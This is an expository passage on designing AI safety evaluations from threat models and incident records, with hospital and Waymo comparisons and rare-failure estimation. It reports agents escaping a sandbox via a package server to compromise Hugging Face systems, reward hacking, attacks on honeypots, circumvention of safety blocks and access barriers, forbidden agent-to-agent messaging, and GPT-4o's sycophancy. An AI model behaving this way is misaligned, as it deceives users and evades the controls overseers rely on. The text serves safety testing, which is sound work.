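In the Agent Incident Registry, 34 of the 81 harmful events in which a generative system took the action were safety failures without an attacker. That is 42%, compared with 86% for ROGUE-AI. The two collections cover somewhat different years and apply different rules, so a developer cannot take either figure as the share of its budget to spend on tests without attackers. Both figures support spending a substantial part of the budget on such tests.

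The choice of incidents to rebuild introduces another bias. Under a fixed rule, the collection started with the best-documented one or two incidents from each class, whether the class contained 27 incidents or one. This is a sensible way to get broad coverage, but it gives rare kinds of incident extra weight in the average. Of the final 108 replications, 48 had no attacker, compared with 62 of the 72 harmful incidents. The last column of the table shows the results reweighted to match the proportions among the harmful incidents.

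| Model | Harm, attacker | Harm, no attacker | Harm, all replications | Harm, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16% | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 26% | 19% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 29% | 33% | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's six-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol disappears, and Gemini and DeepSeek change places. The paper reports that all five models did more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, but in the table the difference for DeepSeek was only one percentage point. Other attacks worked much better than prompt injection. When the user had installed a malicious add-on, the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions.

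Reweighting still doesn't produce a failure rate for real use, because every incident session includes the hazard. If one coding task in 10,000 involved such a hazard and the agent failed in a quarter of those tasks, it would fail this way in one task in 40,000. ROGUE-AI measures how often agents fail when the hazard is present, but nobody has measured how often they meet such hazards in real use.

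None of this matters much to a developer looking for a fix. Wang and colleagues took the replications on which a model had caused harm in at least two of three runs and added a note naming the hazard and its consequence after every tool output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in one of its 40 sessions, and the other four models did so in at most 62% of theirs. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%. This control was needed because regression to the mean alone could have lowered the rates on items chosen for past failures. Repeating the rule in the user's message left the harm rate at 67% to 80%.

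Rebuilt incidents also make good regression tests, much like saved jailbreaks, and running the whole set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies on another 30, which might have been easier or harder than those 63. Because the replications are public, future models may train on them. There is little sign so far that models recognize the incidents. Given the opening of each replication, three models could name the right incident for only 12 of the 108.

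### A test for flattery after the GPT-4o rollback

Developers also write tests after their own incidents. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company said that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had probably caused the problem in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

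The results of OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test used for release decisions measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed that risk before.

The GPT-5 System Card, published that August, included such a test. It used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw a bad response. Lower scores are better, and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, 64% below the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In an early trial with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Test results matched real use much more closely for sycophancy than for harassment or violence, perhaps because the sycophancy test's messages resembled ordinary traffic.

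OpenAI had trained GPT-5 directly against this failure by scoring its answers to representative conversations for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward. The test therefore shows that the training worked on the behaviour it targeted, but would be weak evidence about other ways of pleasing users. The trial with real users is better evidence of improvement because the conversations were new. However, it doesn't compare GPT-5 with the version that caused the incident, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

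### A honeypot after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the attack-writing test described earlier, on models without their usual safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it as a message board, broke through it to the internet and searched for answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

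OpenAI's technical report attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. During one of the research model's training runs, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common and some had earned rewards, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the behaviour.

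The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is stronger. OpenAI counted 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) calculates from these figures that such coordination was about 47 times as common, per task, on the unsolved tasks as on the others.

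Bouke also separates two things that an incident combines:

chance of an escape at each attempt = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

In 20 of the 22 audited incident reports, the environment let an action outside the agent's permitted scope take effect. A company can prevent a repeat by strengthening the environment, changing the agent, or both. OpenAI did both, then built a test designed mainly to measure whether the agent attempts such actions.

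For this test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a honeypot, a tempting target that the agent has no permission to attack. In one version, the honeypot is an internal package server with a flaw in how it renews access tokens, the kind of flaw agents had exploited in the real package server two weeks before the break-in. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

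Sol took part in the incident that inspired the test, so it is partly a selecting model, while OpenAI states that Astra was not involved. The smaller Luna models may offer a fairer comparison, since OpenAI doesn't list Luna among the models that took part. On a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Luna attacked the honeypot in 19.7% of runs and Sol in 59.6%, while the GPT-6 models never did. The GPT-6 models therefore improved on Luna as well as Sol, although Luna may share some of Sol's weaknesses.

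OpenAI states that it didn't build honeypot environments for Astra's training to target this test or reproduce the incident. It says the training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and after the incident it announced new training measures for each kind of misbehaviour it had seen. In the system card, OpenAI gives a firmer assurance about two related tests, which it built after Astra's training was complete, but it doesn't say the same about the honeypot.

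Those two tests give some idea of how far the training carries over. In one, a second model blocks an agent's action as unsafe. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent meets an ordinary barrier at work, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these barriers were low-stakes, but 19% is much worse than the perfect result on the honeypot.

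An outside test produced a similar warning. The UK's AI Security Institute built simulated hacking challenges based on other recent cases, in which models had attacked real open-source software projects to get at a target. In the challenges, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, so these results may overstate how often it would do this in reality. Suspicion could also have improved its honeypot score, since OpenAI found that, in that test, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

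OpenAI and Wang and colleagues each also built tests from the agents' use of a message board. OpenAI's test supplies a board already full of bad instructions, and the company revised the test repeatedly to draw out misbehaviour. In runs where the model found the board, Sol carried out the specified unauthorised action in 52%, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none.

Wang and colleagues instead tested whether agents would start communicating at all. They gave 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents separate tasks but withheld a necessary key from half of them. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. None of the 70 posted anything when the same line listed a read-only server. In further runs with an explicit rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. No agent obtained a key this way, because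 no agent with a key opened the board.

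## Test sets that combine expectation and outcome

A developer that has both a threat model and a record of observed failures can combine them in at least four ways. The table applies each to the invented coding assistant, whose security team fears hostile web pages and has seen file deletions in the logs.

| Combination | How the team would build the test | What it gains | Which bias it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
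| Union | Pool the hostile pages with the tidying requests from the logs | Misses only what both lists leave out | The pooled score depends on how many items come from each list |
| Intersection | Write hostile pages and keep those that hijack the current version | Every item concerns a feared harm and has worked at least once | Omits unforeseen risks, and also feared ones that this version happened to resist |
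| Incidents as seeds | Vary the folder, the wording and the tools in each deletion case | More items, and less dependence on the original wording | Items stay close to failures that somebody noticed |
| Weighted oversampling | Fill half the test with risky requests, then correct for how common they are | Enough risky items to measure, plus an estimate for real use | Misses any region that nobody sampled, and inherits errors in the assumed shares |

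The gain from a union depends on how much the two lists overlap, which several hospitals have measured.

### Foreseen hazards and reported incidents in hospitals

Hospitals often use a method called failure mode and effects analysis. Staff map the steps of a process, list what could go wrong at each one, and score every possible failure for severity, frequency and how hard it would be to detect. Researchers can then check how many of the incidents staff reported match a type of failure on the list.

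*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) did this for two antibiotics at two English hospitals. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) studied lung radiotherapy at another English centre. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) covered a German radiotherapy department.

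| Study | Relevant incident reports | Of a kind that staff had foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 91 (68%) |

Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite an earlier radiotherapy study with a similar result of 20 out of 33. The German figure may be a little high, because staff reported incidents on a screen that offered the foreseen failures as buttons, which probably encouraged them to pick one.

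Many of the missed incidents were omissions or delays. Seven of the nine that the antibiotic teams had not foreseen were doses that patients never received, which was also the failure staff reported most often. In lung radiotherapy, six of the 13 missed incidents were delays and three were problems with appointments. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their team mainly discussed wrong actions and paid little attention to missing or late ones. A threat model that lists harmful things an AI model might do could have the same gap.

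The German results suggest that incident reports can add more than trivial cases to an expert list, although most of the incidents missed in lung radiotherapy were minor. The department derived 16 new kinds of failure from its reports, and their risk scores did not differ significantly from those of the 23 on the original list. That comparison is too small to show that the two groups are equally serious, but some of the new failures, such as giving a patient the wrong treatment plan, clearly could be serious.

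Asking more experts is a poor substitute for collecting reports. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, had two groups of staff from the same blood-thinner clinic look for risks on the same day, each with a different method. One group found 61 and the other 72, with only about 23 in common. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and Potts and colleagues applied the same formula to the two lists:

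estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries. The formula gives a total of about 190 risks, of which the two groups together had found about 110, or 58%. It assumes that the groups worked independently, but they shared facilitators and a diagram of the clinic's work. They therefore probably missed some of the same risks, and the true total may be higher. Both lists largely left out communication with family doctors and other services because the diagram covered only the clinic itself. Investigations of past incidents had identified this communication as a major problem.

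### Pooling the lists or keeping only the overlap

A union can be much larger than an intersection, as the German department's figures show. Staff had foreseen 23 kinds of failure. Over 15 months, reports confirmed 11 of these and added the 16 new ones, so a union contains 39 kinds of failure and an intersection 11. The intersection would drop 12 foreseen kinds that nobody reported, perhaps because existing checks prevented them or because they are rare. Neither is a good reason to stop testing for a catastrophic failure.

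A union has the better coverage, but its overall score means very little because it depends on how many items come from each source. Suppose the coding assistant fails 2% of 500 items from the threat model and 40% of 100 items from the logs, for a pooled failure rate of 8.3%. If the team adds another 100 items from the logs and the assistant fails 40% of those too, the pooled rate rises to 12.9% although the assistant hasn't changed. The team should therefore publish a separate score for each source.

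Red-teamers often keep only the items that were both expected to be risky and observed to cause a failure, because this gives them a small set of attacks that work. In the Gray Swan contests, for instance, the organisers decided in advance which behaviours counted as violations, then kept only successful attempts to cause them. Such a set leaves out anything that either method misses. It also puts the model used to select the items at a disadvantage and accumulates badly graded items. The team can reduce these problems with little extra work by keeping a random sample of the items that the selecting model passed.

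### Expert guidance and incidents in a test for child safety

Incidents of any one kind are often scarce, so some developers use each one as a seed for several new test items. These items deliberately differ from the reported event, whereas the ROGUE-AI replications stay as close to it as possible. According to Kumar and colleagues, records from their Agent Incident Registry now serve as seeds for automatically generated attack scenarios.

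Kong (2026) combined seeds with expert guidance in *Child Safety in Generative AI*. Kong took the categories, which include privacy, mental health, relationships and education, from five guides by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations, then searched two public incident databases for risks the guides had left out. Of about 250 reports that matched the search terms, 90 were relevant, and most of those fitted a category already in the guides.

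The incidents had more influence on the items. Kong took 13 education incidents in which someone had interacted with an AI system. For each incident, Kong had a small language model write five harmful prompts that a pupil might have typed. Kong then added 65 harmless prompts to the 65 harmful ones.

The guides gave Kong headings but no record of what pupils had done. The incidents supplied that record, but it was uneven, with 37 of the 65 unsafe prompts concerning cheating and only five concerning stress or anxiety about schoolwork. The expert categories reveal this imbalance and show that five of the six categories have no items yet. Kong did not build a version from either source alone, so nobody has measured what combining them adds. The 65 prompts also come from only 13 events.

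Kong used the set to test three versions of Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe messages. They caught between 48% and 51% of the unsafe prompts, and two of them missed a plain request for a way to cheat in a maths test. Some of the misses may come from different definitions, since a safety filter's designers might not consider cheating unsafe. Kong recognises that "unsafe" is vague here and wants teachers to help define it.

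### Waymo's library of near-collisions

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has far more data to combine. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of how the car responds when another road user suddenly does something dangerous. The engineers first list combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road features, and discard those that could not lead to a conflict. They check the list against national crash databases to make sure it includes every known type of crash. Police reports contain little detail about the seconds before a collision, so the engineers also use video of human drivers' crashes and near-crashes. Finally, they add events from Waymo's own test drives that are still missing.

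The crash records are selected by outcome, but they record the failures of human drivers, so they don't put Waymo's software at a special disadvantage. They also show how other people start collisions. Waymo uses other methods to look for mistakes that only an automated car would make, because these records can't show them.

When Waymo prepared to expand from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco and central Phoenix, dangerous encounters were too rare in its test drives to supply enough scenarios. The engineers instead measured how often the cars met situations that might lead to one. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the suburbs, and fast scooters or skateboards close to the car were 17 times as common in the new areas. The engineers used this traffic data to choose which situations to test, and their own judgement to decide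 what might go wrong in them. They then staged or simulated scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter swerves out of a crossing, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues state that the test isn't meant to estimate a crash rate. Waymo compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road in the same scenarios. Within each group of similar scenarios, the software must cause no more collisions or serious injuries than the model driver. The engineers also check that each group can distinguish model drivers that react faster from those that react more slowly, because little can be learned from a collision that all of them avoid or none of them can.

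The researchers all worked at Waymo, and they don't report how many scenarios came from each source. Their account is a good guide to combining sources, but unlike the hospital studies, it doesn't measure the overlap between them.

### Oversampling risky inputs and correcting the score

A developer that wants a failure rate for real use has to weight the results by how often each type of request occurs. Suppose high-risk requests make up 2% of the coding assistant's use. The team wants to study them closely, so it fills half of a 2,000-item test with them and half with ordinary requests. The assistant fails 10% of the high-risk items and 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

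| | High-risk requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 2% | 98% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Failures in 1,000 items | 100 | 1 |
| Weighted failures | 4 | 1.96 |

The raw score is 101 failures in 2,000 items, or 5.05%. The weighted score is 5.96 in 2,000, or about 0.30%, so the raw score overstates the failure rate in use by a factor of about 17.

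The corrected rate depends on the assumed share of high-risk requests in traffic. If that share is really 4% rather than the assumed 2%, the true failure rate is about 0.50%. Experts' guesses are an unreliable basis for estimating the share. In the antibiotic study, Shebl and colleagues found almost no relation between how often staff expected a failure and how often the hospital recorded it. A better way is to draw requests at random from the logs and label each one as high-risk or ordinary, which doesn't require running the assistant. With 2,000 labelled requests, the 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. This error alone would put the estimated failure rate between about 0.24% and 0.36%.

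A missed region does more harm because nothing in the results reveals it, as with the untested tidying requests earlier. Suppose another 1% of requests fail 20% of the time, but the team had counted them as ordinary and didn't think of them when writing its ordinary items by hand. The true rate is again about 0.50%, but the weighted estimate stays at 0.30%. If the team had drawn its 1,000 ordinary items at random from real use, about ten would have been of this kind and two would probably have failed.

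*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) includes this safeguard by adding random draws from the full range of inputs to a sample concentrated on likely failures. The random draws also keep the weights from becoming extreme. When half of the draws come from real use, no item can have a weight above two.

Even so, a few results can dominate the estimate. In the example, one ordinary failure counts as much as 49 high-risk ones. There is a 37% chance that no ordinary item fails, which would lower the estimate to 0.20%, while two failures would raise it to 0.40%. The standard error is 0.10 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.12 of a plain random sample of the same size. The overall estimate would be most precise, with a standard error of 0.08, if only about 16% of the test items were high-risk. But an even split includes 1,000 high-risk items, compared with about 40 in a random sample,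 so it measures the failures the team fears most much better.

Some developers use a program to predict the risk of each input and sample according to the predicted risk. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the inputs into groups and then weighting the sampling within each group, which limits the damage from poor predictions.

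Weighting can't correct the bias introduced by items that were added to a test because a model failed them. To calculate a weight, the team must know the item's chance of selection. For these items, that chance is the model's probability of failing them, which is what the team is trying to measure. Items from the logs therefore belong in a separate regression score.

### Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

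Weighting ordinary test results only works if some items fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied what to do when none would. Wu and Hilton used tiny language models with one to four layers and estimated the chance that a random input would make a model produce one particular token, a word or piece of a word. These chances were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true values with over four billion runs per setting, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

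Wu and Hilton's best methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the target token likely, sampled from those, and reweighted the results to match the original input distribution. Wu and Hilton point out that evaluators can use any red-teaming method this way if they can calculate the weights. Like red-teaming, the estimate then misses any failure that the search doesn't find. They also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which doesn't require finding an example. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

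*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their error measure was undefined when an estimate was zero, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model wouldn't have.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, moved to full-size models, mostly older versions of Claude, and to dangerous requests. Their starting point was that a query which gets a refusal may still have a small chance p of getting a harmful answer. They measured p for 100 to 1,000 queries, converted it to a score s = −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

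log(share of queries that score at least s) = a × s + b

Extending the line to a share of one in 90,000 gives a forecast for the most dangerous of 90,000 queries. Experts choose the harm and the source of the queries, and the measured near-failures determine the forecast. The method therefore combines expectation and outcome without needing an actual failure.

Jones and colleagues tested it on requests about ten chemical and nine biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If both of these figures are for the same forecasts, the 28% that missed the tenfold range must have been off by more than 3,000-fold on average. Many of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities,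 since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure the developer. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

In most of these tests, p was the chance that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, and its average error was only about 1.5-fold.

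All the forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. In the experiments this was true by design, because one language model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers change their methods.

Measuring p by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made it cheaper by applying importance weights to a model's answers:

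1. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, a technique called activation steering.
2. They blend this unsafe version with the original model, or switch back to the original after the first few words, so that the answers remain ones the original might give.
3. They sample answers to a query and have a judge, another language model, mark the harmful ones.
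4. They multiply each harmful answer by the chance that the original model would write it, divided by the chance that the unsafe version would.

If the chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples will contain none 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples of the unsafe version. Across their tests, the method matched the results of plain sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

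Angell and colleagues also showed how little a single answer reveals. They gave five small open models the 313 StrongREJECT prompts without any jailbreak. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts. After 10,000 samples per prompt, they had given at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of the prompts, respectively. Judge errors could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of prompts would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and the weighted estimates have the same problem.

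The wording of a prompt also greatly affects the risk. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rephrase 309 of the prompts 25 times each, without trying to trick the model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. A test with only one version of each feared request can therefore badly misjudge the risk. The researchers could use 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70% well. This is easier than predicting the risk for new subjects, since a random split would have put versions of almost every question in both groups.

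Plain sampling could confirm the estimates only down to about one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion, and nobody has checked those. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that weighting can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. Its method takes one batch of answers from a single altered model and uses the failures in it to estimate both the failure rate and how fast that rate changes with the strength of the alteration. It then extrapolates to the model under test and uses the weighted estimate from the same batch as a cross-check. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model, repeatedly shifting sampling effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

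Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can use it only on open models. They used fixed lists of prompts, and suggest next estimating risk on a realistic sample of ordinary prompts. A developer could take that sample from the conversations it already replays before a release. This would help the developer measure a failure that occurs in one of every million answers to a common request. The sample would still miss a request that only one user in ten million makes, even if the model fails on it every time.
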